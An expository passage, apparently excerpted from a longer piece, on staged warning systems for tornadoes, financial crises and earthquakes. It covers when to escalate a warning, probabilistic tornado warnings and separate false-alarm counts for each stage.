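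Several existing systems work in stages. A US tornado watch means people should stay alert, and a tornado warning means they should take shelter. Holopainen and Sarlin weight missed crises heavily because they treat a signal as a reason for an internal investigation. They expect a false alarm to do serious harm only if the authorities announce it publicly, so a public announcement needs a higher threshold. For earthquakes, the US Geological Survey's *Earthquake early warning new study examines safety potentials and limits* quotes the seismologist Men-Andrin Meier on first steps that cause little disruption, such as slowing trains, putting down saws and chemicals, and moving away from warehouse racks. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, which Minson and colleagues estimate would cost more than $250 million, needs much stronger evidence.

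Forecasters can also publish a probability and let each person choose when to act. Most people in Ugarov's survey said they would do something, even if they only looked for more information, once the chance of a tornado within 10 miles reached 20%. More said they would take shelter as the danger became imminent. He estimates that replacing yes-or-no tornado warnings with probabilities would be worth $76 million to $139 million a year in the United States, through fewer casualties and better use of people's time. This estimate assumes that people would act as they said they would.

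A staged system also needs a separate count of false alarms for each stage, because each stage affects different people. In the flood example, drivers would stand by for nothing 82 times, but residents would leave their homes for nothing only nine times.
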